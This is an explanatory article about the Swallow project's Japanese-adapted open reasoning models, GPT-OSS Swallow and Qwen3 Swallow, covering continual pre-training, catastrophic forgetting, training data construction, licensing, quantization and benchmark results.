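# GPT-OSS Swallow and Qwen3 Swallow: open reasoning models adapted to Japanese

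## How an open language model is adapted to Japanese

GPT-OSS Swallow and Qwen3 Swallow are two families of large language models for Japanese and English. Institute of Science Tokyo, a national university, and the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a public research institute, released them on 20 February 2026 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The two institutions started with published models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen3, and trained them further on Japanese and English text, mathematics and program code. Their joint project, Swallow LLM, has worked this way since 2023. The 2026 models are its first to reason at length before answering, an ability that further training can easily destroy.

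### Tokens, parameters and training

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token is. Tokens can be words, parts of words, single characters or, where a character is missing from the model's vocabulary, the raw bytes that encode it. To produce text, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation. The calculation uses adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights, which training changes gradually to improve the predictions. An 8B model has about eight billion parameters.

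Developers usually train a language model in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, mostly web pages, and picks up grammar and facts in the process. It can then continue a text but is poor at following instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. This phase usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example prompts paired with the responses it should give. Reinforcement learning often follows, in which the model produces its own responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

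An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. A company can run such a model on its own machines, which keeps confidential text within the company, and can train it further for its own purposes. Swallow LLM's *GPT-OSS Swallow* (2026), the release page for that family, gives both as reasons for publishing the weights. The Swallow project itself depends on being able to train open models further.

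A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. It therefore needs less computation per token than a dense model of the same size. Qwen3 30B-A3B, for instance, has about 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion for each token.

### Reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long working, called a reasoning trace, before it gives its answer. Naoaki Okazaki, the professor who leads the Swallow project, gives an example in seminar slides on building such models (Okazaki, in *継続事前学習による推論型大規模言語モデルの構築*). The larger gpt-oss model received a problem in Japanese that asked for a + b + c, where the graph of f(x) = 2x/(x² − 5x − 14) has vertical asymptotes x = a and x = b and a horizontal asymptote y = c. The trace, which is in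 English, factors the denominator into (x − 7)(x + 2) and arrives at "Then a+b+c = 7 + (-2) + 0 = 5. Answer 5." It then contains a reminder that the solution has to be in Japanese. The model's answer follows in Japanese, with 5 on the last line, where a program can check it against the correct value.

A trace may also contain a plan, a false start or a check of the result. The extra tokens take more time and money to generate, but they raise accuracy on hard problems in mathematics, science and programming. OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 made the approach widely known.

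### Why adapt a foreign model, and what can go wrong

Llama 2, the open-weight model that Meta released in 2023, shows why Japanese researchers saw a need to adapt open models. Its pre-training data was about 90% English and about 0.1% Japanese, according to Swallow LLM. The Swallow team judged that training a new model from scratch in both languages would take too much computing power, so it chose continual pre-training, which means training an existing model further on a large body of text to give it new knowledge or language skills. Continual pre-training uses the same next-token prediction as the original pre-training, but starts from weights that already encode a great deal.

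Adapting an existing model took far less training than building one from scratch. In *Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation*, the project's founding paper, Fujii, Nakamura and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 on about 100 billion further tokens. For the 70B model this took some 5 × 10²² arithmetic operations, or about two weeks at the speed they reported for 256 graphics processors (GPUs). PLaMo-13b, which a Japanese developer had trained from scratch, had needed 1.5 trillion tokens, fifteen times as many. It averaged 29.2 on the team's eight Japanese tests, while Swallow 13B averaged 46.3. Most of that lead came from Llama 2 13B, which scored 39.6 before the further training. Adaptation thus lets a university benefit from a training run it could not afford and spend its own budget on what the model lacks. Llama 2 chiefly lacked knowledge, and the largest improvements came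 on questions about Japan and general facts in Japanese.

The main danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erodes old skills. The same weights store both, and training on Japanese web pages does not reward the model for keeping its English. Fujii and colleagues tried to prevent this with replay, mixing some of the original training data into the new. Meta had not released Llama 2's data, so the team used other English text for 10% of the mixture. The average English score still fell, by 2.3 points for the 70B model and 5.0 for the 7B. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge in English, the 7B model dropped from 62.7 to 48.4.

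Okazaki reports that plain continual pre-training turns gpt-oss or Qwen3 back into a non-reasoning model, with a large loss of performance. This is probably because the model learns to write reasoning traces in post-training, and ordinary web text contains almost none. Training on hundreds of billions of tokens of such text would then teach it to answer without reasoning first. Swallow LLM's *Qwen3 Swallow* (2026) describes a related problem in a first version of that model, which failed to reason in depth when the prompt was in Japanese and did not always end its traces properly. The team did not release that version. For the released models, it mixed reasoning traces into the continual pre-training data.

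### The laboratories, their funders and their computers

Two laboratories at Institute of Science Tokyo do most of the work, together with researchers at AIST. Okazaki's laboratory, which specialises in language processing, oversees the training text, and Rio Yokota's, which specialises in high-performance computing, runs the training. Sakae Mizuki, who belongs to both institutions, leads instruction tuning and evaluation, and Hiroya Takamura of AIST manages the project. The group is small compared with the companies whose models it adapts. Swallow LLM listed 24 current members in 2026, of whom 17 were students.

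The university was called Tokyo Institute of Technology until October 2024, when it merged with Tokyo Medical and Dental University, so the older Swallow papers use its former name. Some press reports on the 2026 models mistakenly credited Tokyo University of Science, a private university that had no part in the project.

Most of the funding is public. Money for the 2026 models came from AIST's own policy budget, the education ministry (MEXT) and the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science. Qwen3 Swallow also received a grant from the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), a state funding agency that had supported the first Swallow models.

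Training ran on two supercomputers. ABCI 3.0, which AIST opened to users in January 2025, has 6,128 Nvidia H200 GPUs and a peak speed of 6.2 exaflops, or 6.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, at the reduced numerical precision common in AI work. TSUBAME 4.0, at the university, has 960 of the slightly older H100 GPUs and peaks at 0.95 exaflops. The team had to leave an updated 70B model unfinished when AIST closed the previous ABCI at the end of October 2024. It trained its next model on rented Amazon servers because it was not yet known when ABCI 3.0 would be available.

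### Swallow before reasoning models, 2023–2025

The first Swallow models, in sizes of 7B, 13B and 70B, came out on 19 December 2023. Tokyo Institute of Technology's press release, *日本語に強い大規模言語モデル「Swallow」を公開* (2023), described the work as teaching Japanese to a model that was good at English. One difficulty was that Llama 2's vocabulary lacked many common characters, such as 猫 (cat), and represented each one as three separate bytes. The seven characters of 吾輩は猫である ("I am a cat", the opening of a famous novel) took up 13 tokens. The team added Japanese characters and word parts to the vocabulary, 11,176 in total according to Fujii and colleagues. The usual figure of 16,000 was the target size of the Japanese list.

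Shorter sequences make a model faster and cheaper to run, but the size of the gain is not entirely clear. The paper reports a 56.2% cut in tokens and a 78% gain in text-generation efficiency. These figures agree only if the token count fell *to* 56.2% of its former level, a cut of about 44%, which is close to the 42% reduction the team quoted later. Scores hardly changed, except in summarisation, where they fell by 5 to 15%.

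In March 2024 the team adapted two models from the French company Mistral AI. Swallow LLM's *Swallow (Mistral)* (2024) describes the adaptation of Mixtral 8x7B, the larger of the two, as the first open mixture-of-experts model strengthened in Japanese. The team also added program code to the training data because the first Swallow models were weak at arithmetic and programming.

The team stopped enlarging the vocabulary with Llama 3 Swallow, released in the summer of 2024. Llama 3's vocabulary already included 2,314 Chinese characters, compared with 700 in Llama 2's, and the team found in a trial that 48,000 extra entries would shorten tokenized Japanese text by only 20%. Keeping the vocabulary unchanged also made it easier to combine models by adding and subtracting their weights. The team subtracted the weights of Meta's pre-trained Llama 3 from those of its post-trained version and added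 the difference, known as a chat vector, to its own Japanese model. This transferred much of the effect of Meta's post-training without repeating the training.

For Llama 3.1 Swallow, in October 2024, the team mainly changed how it chose training text. It gathered 8.3 billion Japanese web pages, removed duplicates, and trained a small classifier on academic Wikipedia articles to pick out pages of educational value. It also reworked the English and code data to limit forgetting. Swallow LLM's *Llama 3.1 Swallow* (2024) reports that the first 7B model had lost 6.1 points in English, while the new 8B model lost 0.6 and the new 70B model gained. However, the 70B model scored no better in Japanese than its predecessor from that summer, and the team suspected that its efforts to preserve English were the reason.

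For Llama 3.3 Swallow (70B, March 2025), the team added synthetic text to the training data, made by having another model rephrase educational pages as questions and answers. Accuracy on NIILC, a set of Japanese encyclopedic questions, rose from 57.0% to 73.2%, but performance on programming from Japanese instructions fell by 14.0 points. The drop had been more than 20 points in earlier trials, before the team had a language model rewrite the code in the training data to a cleaner standard, according to Swallow LLM's *Llama 3.3 Swallow* (2025). Fine-tuning on a million programming examples then recovered most of the remaining loss. This is the clearest case of forgetting in the project's history, and it suggests that the quality of the replayed material matters as well as its quantity.

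In May 2025 the team applied the same recipe to the 2B, 9B and 27B versions of Google's Gemma 2, using Google's processors. The table shows the change in average score, in points, from continual pre-training alone, wherever the team reported scores for both languages. The tests changed over time, so figures from different years are only roughly comparable.

| Starting model | Swallow release | Japanese | English |
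|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Dec 2023 | +7.4 | −5.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | Dec 2023 | +6.7 | −4.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | Dec 2023 | +7.0 | −2.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Mar 2024 | +8.1 | −5.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Mar 2024 | +7.2 | −2.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | Jul 2024 | +2.5 | −1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Oct 2024 | +2.7 | +1.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | May 2025 | +7.3 | −1.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | May 2025 | +5.8 | −0.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | May 2025 | +4.8 | +1.0 |

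Larger models lost less of their English ability, and the losses shrank as the team improved its data. The Japanese gains also shrank at 70B, where the later Llama models were already much better at Japanese before adaptation. Post-training could still weaken a model's English. The team fine-tuned its Gemma models only on Japanese dialogue, and Swallow LLM's *Gemma-2-Llama Swallow* (2025) reports that the finished 2B model scored 5.8 points lower in English than Google's post-trained version.

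The last non-reasoning model, Llama 3.1 Swallow 8B v0.5, was released on 25 June 2025. It was far better at code and mathematics than the previous version, but Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base, a general multilingual model with no special Japanese training, had a slightly higher average on the Japanese tests (0.551 against 0.543). Swallow LLM's *Llama 3.1 Swallow v0.5* (2025) recommended Qwen3 for mathematics and programming, but gave Swallow the advantage in Japanese question answering and translation. The team left reasoning models out of the comparison because it did not think the results would be fair. Its tests put worked examples in the prompt, a format that had lowered the scores of some models derived from DeepSeek-R1 by up to 30 points. Over the following months, the team built a new set of harder tests and began work on Qwen3 and gpt-oss.

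## The released models, their starting points and their licence

The February 2026 release consisted of thirteen models in five sizes, not counting compressed copies. The team trained each size in three stages: continual pre-training (CPT), supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). It released Qwen3 Swallow models from all three stages, but GPT-OSS Swallow models only from the last two. The RL versions are the finished models, and the team describes the others as experimental.

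| Model | Parameters: total (active per token) | Starting model | Version | Published stages | 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Swallow 8B | 8.2B (all) | Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.2 | CPT, SFT, RL | AWQ |
| Qwen3 Swallow 30B-A3B | 31B (3.3B) | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 0.2 | CPT, SFT, RL | AWQ |
| Qwen3 Swallow 32B | 33B (all) | Qwen3-32B, post-trained | 0.2 | CPT, SFT, RL | AWQ |
| GPT-OSS Swallow 20B | 21B (3.6B) | gpt-oss-20b, post-trained | 0.1 | SFT, RL | MXFP4 |
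| GPT-OSS Swallow 120B | 117B (5.1B) | gpt-oss-120b, post-trained | 0.1 | SFT, RL | MXFP4 |

The parameter counts for gpt-oss come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss 登場* (2025), the Chinese version of the company's announcement, and those for Qwen3 from the Swallow Project's leaderboard. Three of the five models are mixtures of experts. In gpt-oss-120b, each of the 36 layers has 128 experts and routes each token through four of them. In gpt-oss-20b, each of the 24 layers has 32 experts and also uses four per token.

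The CPT versions of Qwen3 Swallow are public, so outsiders can measure what each training stage added or fine-tune those versions themselves. They can't do either with GPT-OSS Swallow, because the model from its first stage, which is meant to supply new knowledge of Japan, is unpublished.

### Two kinds of starting model

Alibaba published Qwen3 8B and 30B-A3B both with and without post-training. The Swallow team started from the versions without it, which have "Base" in their names. Alibaba never published a base version of Qwen3 32B, and OpenAI released both gpt-oss models only with post-training, so the team had to start from finished reasoning models for these three.

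The difference affects every comparison between a Swallow model and the original. Qwen3 Swallow 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B both descend from Qwen3-8B-Base, but the first went through the Swallow team's three stages and the second through Alibaba's post-training, so a gap between their scores reflects two complete recipes. If the Swallow model does worse in English, training on Japanese text may have weakened its English, or Alibaba's post-training may have been better. Comparing the Swallow model with the base model does not show which explanation is right, because a base model does poorly on tests that require long reasoning, and almost any competent post-training would look like a large gain.

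Training for Qwen3 Swallow 32B and GPT-OSS Swallow started from the original models, which could already reason. Comparing each model with its original therefore measures the effect of the further training, and a drop in score larger than the test's noise is a real loss.

The team also had different aims for the two families. According to a developer's list of current work, the team aimed for Qwen3 Swallow to surpass Qwen3 in Japanese, keep its level of English and show that the team's post-training could match Alibaba's. With GPT-OSS Swallow, the team wanted to find out how to add Japanese knowledge to a model that had already gone through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Despite its name, Qwen3 Swallow 32B is closer to the GPT-OSS family because of its starting point.

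Comparisons within the Qwen3 family need care for the same reason. The 30B-A3B and 32B models have nearly the same total size, and Swallow LLM presents their results together. But the 30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model built from a base checkpoint, while the 32B is a dense model built from a post-trained one, so a difference between them could come from the architecture or the starting checkpoint. The teacher model also complicates comparisons, because gpt-oss-120b wrote the reasoning traces and responses used to train both families. GPT-OSS Swallow 120B therefore learned partly from the output of its own starting model, while the smaller models learned from the output of a larger one, which may account for some of their gains.

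### From Llama and Gemma terms to Apache 2.0

A model's licence can impose conditions on people who use only the model's output. Meta's Llama 3.3 licence, for example, requires anyone who distributes a model trained on Llama's output to include "Llama" in that model's name. Under Google's terms for Gemma, a model trained to imitate Gemma's output is a derivative of Gemma. A developer who uses Llama or Gemma to write or rewrite training text is therefore bound by its terms, whichever model is trained on that text.

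Gemma-2-Llama Swallow started from Google's Gemma 2, but the team used Llama 3.3 to generate part of the programming data. Swallow LLM therefore treated the model as a derivative of Llama 3.3, put "Llama" in its name and required users to follow both Google's and Meta's terms. Llama 3.3 Swallow started from Meta's model, but Swallow LLM told users to observe Google's restrictions on use as well. For the last non-reasoning model, the Swallow Project (2025) trained a Llama model on chat responses written by Gemma 3 27B.

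Much of the Llama-generated text came from the team's own code and mathematics datasets, SwallowCode and SwallowMath. In *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to rewrite public material into 16.1 billion tokens of Python code and about 2.3 billion tokens of mathematics. They called the datasets "openly licensed", but released them under the Llama 3.3 Community License. If the team had trained Qwen3 or gpt-oss on them, it could not have released the resulting models under Apache 2.0 alone, even though both starting models are under that licence.

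The team therefore made second versions of the two datasets. The Swallow Project (2025) says it did so because it wanted more permissive terms and because the first versions were too small. It used Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, an Apache-licensed model, to rewrite the code for the new code dataset. It also replaced the Gemma responses in its chat data with responses from gpt-oss-120b, and used the same model to turn Japanese web pages into questions and answers. For reinforcement learning, it took mathematics problems from the Allen Institute for AI's Dolci-Think-RL-7B dataset and kept only those for which it had found no licensing problem.

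Apache 2.0 allows anyone to use, modify and redistribute the models, including in commercial products. It grants rights to any patents contributors hold on their contributions. Anyone who redistributes the models must include the licence, keep existing notices and mark the files they have changed. They do not have to publish their modifications or follow a naming rule, and the licence does not restrict what the models may be used for. A company can therefore train Qwen3 Swallow on its own documents and sell the result or keep it private. OpenAI offers gpt-oss under Apache 2.0 with a separate usage policy, whereas the Swallow team lists only Apache 2.0 for its adapted versions.

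### Open weights and open data

The licence on the weights does not give access to the data they were trained on. Alibaba and OpenAI have not released the pre-training data for Qwen3 and gpt-oss, so outsiders cannot repeat that training or check what went into it. No one can fully reproduce a Swallow model from raw text, because each one is built on Qwen3 or gpt-oss.

The Swallow team is more open about what it added. In *Open Japanese LLMs from academic research and development* (2026), the Swallow Project promises to share its recipes, training data and experimental results, and counts 17 published datasets as of February 2026. SwallowCode-v2 and SwallowMath-v2, which the team used to train the 2026 models, are available under Apache 2.0. The first versions are still available under the Llama licence, along with the prompts, processing code and trial models. As of November 2025, the team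 had not yet published the full processing code for SwallowCode-v2 but planned to.

The team has also published Swallow-Nemotron-Post-Training-Dataset-v1, a collection of mathematics, programming and science problems with reasoning traces from gpt-oss-120b. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) used the dataset's mathematics and code portions to train another model.

The Swallow Corpus, a collection of Japanese web text, is the largest part of the continual pre-training data, making up nearly half of it. Swallow LLM describes how the team built the current version but does not announce a download. Okazaki names the raw sources, Common Crawl and a web corpus from Japan's national language institute, and lists the cleaning steps. Another group could build a similar corpus, but it would have to process about 11.6 billion raw pages. The benchmark results are easier to reuse because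 the leaderboard's data has a Creative Commons Attribution licence and the evaluation software has an MIT licence.

### Recommended settings

The team mainly used vLLM, a program for running language models on a server, and recommends the same sampling settings for both families: temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95, top-k 20 and min-p 0. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token, and at 0 it always picks the most likely one. Top-k limits the choice to the 20 most likely tokens, and top-p to the smallest group whose probabilities add up to 95%. Min-p, another filter on unlikely tokens, is off at 0. Most of the benchmark scores published with the release were measured at temperature 0, so they don't exactly reflect performance at the recommended settings. The leaderboard switched to temperature 0.6 for reasoning models in May 2026.

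Swallow LLM advises users to keep the prompt and the output, including the reasoning trace, within 32,768 tokens in total, the sequence length used in training. The original gpt-oss models accept up to 128,000 tokens, but the team neither trained nor tested GPT-OSS Swallow beyond 32,768. The sample code for both families caps the output at 4,096 tokens, which is probably enough for its example task, a one-day Tokyo itinerary. A hard mathematics problem may need far more, and the team allowed up to 24,576 output tokens during reinforcement learning.

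Users of gpt-oss can choose low, medium or high reasoning effort with a line in the system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. The team recommends only medium for GPT-OSS Swallow, because it did not vary the setting in training. The reasoning traces used to train GPT-OSS Swallow also came from gpt-oss-120b at medium effort. Qwen3 Swallow always reasons before answering, and users cannot turn this off.

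### Memory and the 4-bit versions

A mixture-of-experts model saves computation but not memory, because every expert must be in memory in case a token needs it. The standard GPT-OSS Swallow weights seem to be in bf16, which uses two bytes per parameter. In *GPT OSS Swallow 20B RL v0.1 8bit mlx*, the Hugging Face user tocchitocchi describes patching Apple-oriented conversion software to read them in that format. In bf16, the 20B model's weights take up about 42 GB and the 120B's about 234 GB. Processing one conversation at the recommended maximum length typically takes another gigabyte or two. The 20B model therefore fits on one 80 GB GPU. The 120B needs either four of these, because three would leave almost no spare memory, or two H200s with 141 GB each.

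These are nearly three times the requirements of the original models. OpenAI distributes gpt-oss in MXFP4, a 4-bit format in which each block of 32 weights shares a scaling factor, and says that 16 GB of memory is enough for the 20B model and 80 GB for the 120B. The Swallow team later released its own RL models in the same format, according to the model card reproduced in FriendliAI's *GPT OSS Swallow 120B RL v0.1 MXFP4* (2026). At about 4.25 bits per weight, the 20B model would take up 11 GB and the 120B 62 GB. The real files are somewhat larger because some parts stay at higher precision, but OpenAI's memory figures should still hold because the architecture has not changed.

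The team produced 4-bit versions of Qwen3 Swallow using two methods, GPTQ and AWQ. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so both methods round the weights, and both use sample text to limit the resulting errors. As GPTQ rounds the weights, it adjusts those not yet rounded to compensate for the rounding errors. AWQ rescales the weights that matter most for the sample text so that rounding distorts them less.

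The team generated this sample text with the models themselves so that it would contain reasoning traces. It produced 1,024 responses to prompts from the reinforcement learning data, then used a program to discard those with an unfinished trace or a wrong final answer. About 80%, or some 820, remained, though the number varied by model. Because all the prompts were mathematics problems, the procedure did little to directly protect other skills, such as writing Japanese prose.

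On 23 February, three days after the release, the team withdrew the GPTQ versions. The Swallow Project's *Qwen3 Swallow 32B RL v0.2* (2026) attributes the decision to "significant performance degradation" and directs users to the AWQ versions. The team used the same calibration samples for both methods, so the samples alone cannot explain the failure. As of June 2026 the leaderboard had no scores for any 4-bit Swallow model, so users have no public measure of how much accuracy the AWQ and MXFP4 versions lose.

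### The promised paper and later versions

The team said when it released the models that it would publish a technical paper on the training in March 2026. The paper does not seem to have appeared, and the later model card for the MXFP4 version omits the promise and cites only two older papers. The main accounts of the training are therefore the release pages, Okazaki's slides and a blog article by the developers. A peer-reviewed paper on SwallowCode and SwallowMath came out in April 2026, but its experiments cover the first versions of the datasets, which the team had already replaced.

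The only newer Swallow release appears to be the Swallow Project's *Medical Qwen3 Swallow 8B*, a version specialised in medicine. In June 2026 the leaderboard still listed no Swallow models released after February. Qwen3 already had a successor when Qwen3 Swallow came out, as the leaderboard dates Alibaba's first Qwen3.5 models to 16 February 2026, four days earlier. In November 2025 the developers of the SwallowCode and SwallowMath training datasets hoped to make a third version, but called the project's future uncertain because each of them was busy with other research.

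## Continual pre-training on Japanese, English, mathematics and code

Continual pre-training is the first of the three stages and uses far more text than the other two. The team trained each Qwen3 Swallow model on about 200 billion tokens and each GPT-OSS Swallow model on about 400 billion, in sequences of up to 32,768 tokens. Swallow LLM's model card for GPT-OSS Swallow gives the exact total as 419.4 billion. For Qwen3 Swallow 32B, *Qwen3-Swallow-32B-CPT-v0.2* (2026), a page by Featherless, a company that hosts the model, gives 209.7 billion.

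These odd figures probably come from round numbers of training steps. In their experiments on code data, Fujii and colleagues updated the weights after every 4,194,304 tokens (512 sequences of 8,192). At that batch size, 50,000 steps use 209.7 billion tokens and 100,000 steps use 419.4 billion. The release pages give no reason for training GPT-OSS Swallow on twice as much text. This makes the two families harder to compare, because a larger gain in Japanese could come from more Japanese training.

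### What went into the mixture

Okazaki divides the training text into four parts. The token counts in the table apply his percentages to the exact totals.

| Part | Share | Qwen3 Swallow | GPT-OSS Swallow | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese web text | 45% | 94B | 189B | Teach knowledge of Japan |
| English web text | 20% | 42B | 84B | Prevent forgetting of English |
| Mathematics and code | 20% | 42B | 84B | Maintain or improve technical skills |
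| Prompts and responses with reasoning traces | 15% | 31B | 63B | Preserve dialogue and reasoning |

The share of English is 20%, up from 10% for the team's first models in 2023. The original data is unpublished, so the team again had to replay substitutes for it. Most of the English came from Nemotron-CC, Nvidia's cleaned selection of web pages. The team took only the high-quality "actual" pages, not those that a language model had rephrased. It also used English Wikipedia and Cosmopedia, a collection of synthetic textbook-style writing.

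To improve translation, the team added two parallel corpora, Laboro ParaCorpus and Kaken ParaCorpus, which pair Japanese text with equivalent English text. Okazaki's breakdown does not list them separately, and they are presumably a small part of the Japanese and English shares. In the team's earlier experiments with Llama, Laboro ParaCorpus supplied 0.22 billion of 50 billion tokens.

### From web crawl to Swallow Corpus

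The Japanese web text comes from version 3.2 of the Swallow Corpus. The team built this corpus from web pages that the non-profit Common Crawl had collected up to March 2025 and from the national language institute's Japanese web corpus.

Most of the web is not in Japanese, so the team first ran a quick language check that removed about 95% of the pages before any text extraction. In tests for the first version of the corpus, this step made obtaining Japanese text about 15 times faster. The team then ran Trafilatura, an open-source program that separates the main text of a page from its HTML code and menus. Finally, they identified the language of the extracted text more precisely with fastText, a small and fast text classifier.

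Okazaki puts the raw corpus at 11.6 billion pages and 17.3 trillion characters. He does not say when the team counted them, but it was probably after this second check. The average is about 1,490 characters per page, which is plausible for extracted text and far too short for HTML. If the quick check had already removed 95% of the pages, the team must have started with more than 230 billion.

Many of those pages were copies of one another because Common Crawl visits the same sites repeatedly. Checking every pair among the 11.6 billion pages would take about 7 × 10¹⁹ comparisons, so the team wrote a program, doubri, that finds near-duplicates with MinHash.

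MinHash treats a page as a set of short, overlapping character sequences. The similarity of two pages, A and B, is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A hash function turns each sequence into a number that looks random, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each page. The chance that two pages have the same smallest number equals J(A, B). Repeating this with many hash functions gives each page a short list of numbers, and pages whose lists largely agree are near-copies. The program can find these pages by looking up matching numbers, as in an index, without comparing every pair of pages.

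The team then filtered the pages for quality, using simple rules and a classifier distilled from GPT-OSS Safeguard 120B, a version of gpt-oss that OpenAI trained to sort content according to a written policy. Distillation here means that the large model rates a sample of pages and a much smaller one is trained to predict those ratings. The small model uses only n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive characters or words. It might, for instance, score a page higher for phrases used in definitions and lower for phrases from shopping pages. It takes little enough compute to run on billions of pages, unlike a 120B model.

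An n-gram classifier detects vocabulary and style but not sound reasoning or factual accuracy, so a well-written page full of errors may pass. Swallow LLM does not give the large model's criteria or report how often the small model's results matched, so it is hard to tell what kinds of Japanese the filter removed. If it favoured textbook-like writing, for example, a model could have less everyday conversation to learn from.

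Finally, the team removed page footers that text extraction had left in. The finished corpus has 69.2 million pages and 186.8 billion characters, or 0.6% of the raw pages and 1.1% of the raw characters. The remaining pages average 2,698 characters, more than the raw pages.

The corpus may be too small to fill GPT-OSS Swallow's Japanese share of 189 billion tokens in one pass, because a modern tokenizer like that of gpt-oss usually needs less than one token per Japanese character. The team therefore probably trained the model on some pages more than once or filled part of the share with other Japanese text, possibly the questions and answers that gpt-oss-120b wrote from pages in the corpus. Qwen3 Swallow was trained on half as many tokens, so a single pass was probably enough.

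### Rewriting code and mathematics

Adding public code to the mixture does not by itself preserve programming ability. Fujii (2025), in *IHPCSS2025-Kazuki-Fujii*, shows that coding scores gradually fell while an early Llama 3.1 Swallow 8B trained on ordinary open code. He concludes that scores are unlikely to rise unless the new data is better than the data the starting model has already seen. Most developers improve such data by discarding bad files, but the Swallow team had a language model rewrite them, first for SwallowCode and SwallowMath and then for the second versions of both datasets, which were used in the 2026 models.

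For the first SwallowCode, Fujii and colleagues started with about 41 million Python files from The Stack v2, a public collection of code. They discarded files that Python could not compile, which left about 37 million. They then ran pylint, a program that checks code for errors and bad style and scores it from 0 to 10, and kept the 24.1 million files that scored at least 7. They lowered the scores of files that consisted largely of comments.

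Llama 3.3 70B Instruct then rewrote the remaining files in two passes. The first applied Google's Python style guide, giving the code clearer names, explanatory comments and smaller functions. The second supplied missing dependencies, replaced slow algorithms with faster ones and turned trivial snippets into useful examples. The researchers had tried to combine the two passes in one prompt with 19 instructions, but the model followed only some of them.

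To measure the effect of each step, they trained Llama 3.1 8B several times on 50 billion tokens, changing only the code data, which made up 16% of the mixture. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks, and on HumanEval+, which tests the same solutions more thoroughly.

| Code in the training mixture | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
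|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered Python from The Stack v2 | 36.9 | 31.4 |
| After removing files that do not compile | 37.9 | 31.1 |
| After also filtering with pylint | 39.5 | 33.2 |
| After rewriting for style | 48.6 | 41.1 |
| After rewriting for content (SwallowCode) | 54.0 | 48.1 |
| Stack-Edu, a rival dataset built by filtering | 37.0 | 32.0 |

Rewriting accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The gains from filtering are too small to be certain, since scores often moved by one or two points between checkpoints of the same run. Using Llama to grade the files and dropping those with low grades improved on pylint filtering by less than a point, although it used over 80% as much computation as rewriting for style. Mixing equal amounts of filtered and style-rewritten code gave 41.2 on HumanEval, well below the midpoint between the scores for each alone. Translating the comments in a tenth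 of the data into Japanese made almost no difference to either score.

On MBPP, however, another set of Python problems, rewriting for style lowered scores by about 10 points. Many MBPP problems require function names that break Python's conventions, and the trained model changed the names to follow the conventions, so the tests could not find its functions. Fujii and colleagues dropped MBPP as unsuitable. The benchmark does mark some working code as wrong, but a programmer who needs a function with a particular name would run into the same problem.

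SwallowMath began as FineMath-4+, 9.6 billion tokens of web pages with mathematical content. Llama 3.3 removed headers, dates and privacy notices, filled in missing context and wrote out the solutions step by step. The result was about a quarter of the original length. In the same kind of experiment, replacing FineMath-4+ with SwallowMath raised accuracy from 52.9% to 65.4% on GSM8K (school-level word problems) and from 24.0% to 31.6% on MATH (competition problems). Mathematics made up less than 5% of the training text in both runs. Because both runs used the same number of tokens, the budget covered almost all of SwallowMath but only a quarter of FineMath-4+, so some of the gain may come from training on more problems.

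It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from cleaner text and how much from the abilities of the rewriting model. Fujii and colleagues attribute the gains to data quality, but a 70B model that replaces an algorithm or completes a proof also adds knowledge that the 8B model can learn. The researchers checked whether benchmark questions had leaked into the data and found no exact or close matches. They also tested the models on GSM-Plus, which appeared after Llama 3.3's knowledge cutoff, and the score rose from 35.8 to 46.5. This is reassuring, though GSM-Plus consists of altered GSM8K problems and so is not an entirely new test.

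The mixtures above were more than half Japanese. In a further experiment, the researchers switched to 70% English, 20% code and 10% mathematics, and the model scored 58.3 on HumanEval and 70.0 on GSM8K, higher than in any of the Japanese-heavy runs. They suggest that a large share of Japanese may hold back such scores. However, the new mixture also contained more code and twice as much mathematics, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of language from that of the additional code and mathematics.

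### The second versions, and what they could do for stronger models

The team aimed to triple the size of the datasets in their second versions. For SwallowCode-v2, a language model sorted files from The Stack v2 into high, medium and low quality, and Qwen3-235B-A22B rewrote the better ones. The team reports that rewritten medium-quality files produced better models than files from the top tier, so the final dataset consists mainly of rewritten medium-quality files. The team doesn't explain this result, but the medium tier may have offered more variety once the rewriting had fixed its faults.

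For SwallowMath-v2, the team switched from FineMath-4+ to FineMath-3+, which is larger and less strictly filtered. It produced a question-and-answer version and a textbook-style version to make the data more varied. The team says the result is comparable in quality to Nvidia's best open mathematics dataset.

The large gains from the first versions do not carry over to Qwen3 and gpt-oss. Fujii and colleagues chose Llama 3.1 8B for their experiments because Qwen3 and gpt-oss already do so well in mathematics and code that additional data brings only marginal gains. They repeated the code comparison with one other model, the older Qwen2 7B, which scored 49.6 on HumanEval with SwallowCode and 39.3 with Stack-Edu. When the team trained Qwen3-8B-Base on SwallowCode-v2, it reported only that HumanEval scores did not fall. For the 2026 models, then, this data is mainly useful for preserving programming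 ability while the team adds Japanese.

### Reasoning traces from gpt-oss-120b

The remaining 15% of the mixture consists of prompts, reasoning traces and responses, which developers normally save for fine-tuning. The team included this data from the start because when it was introduced only during fine-tuning, models often got stuck while reasoning and never produced an answer.

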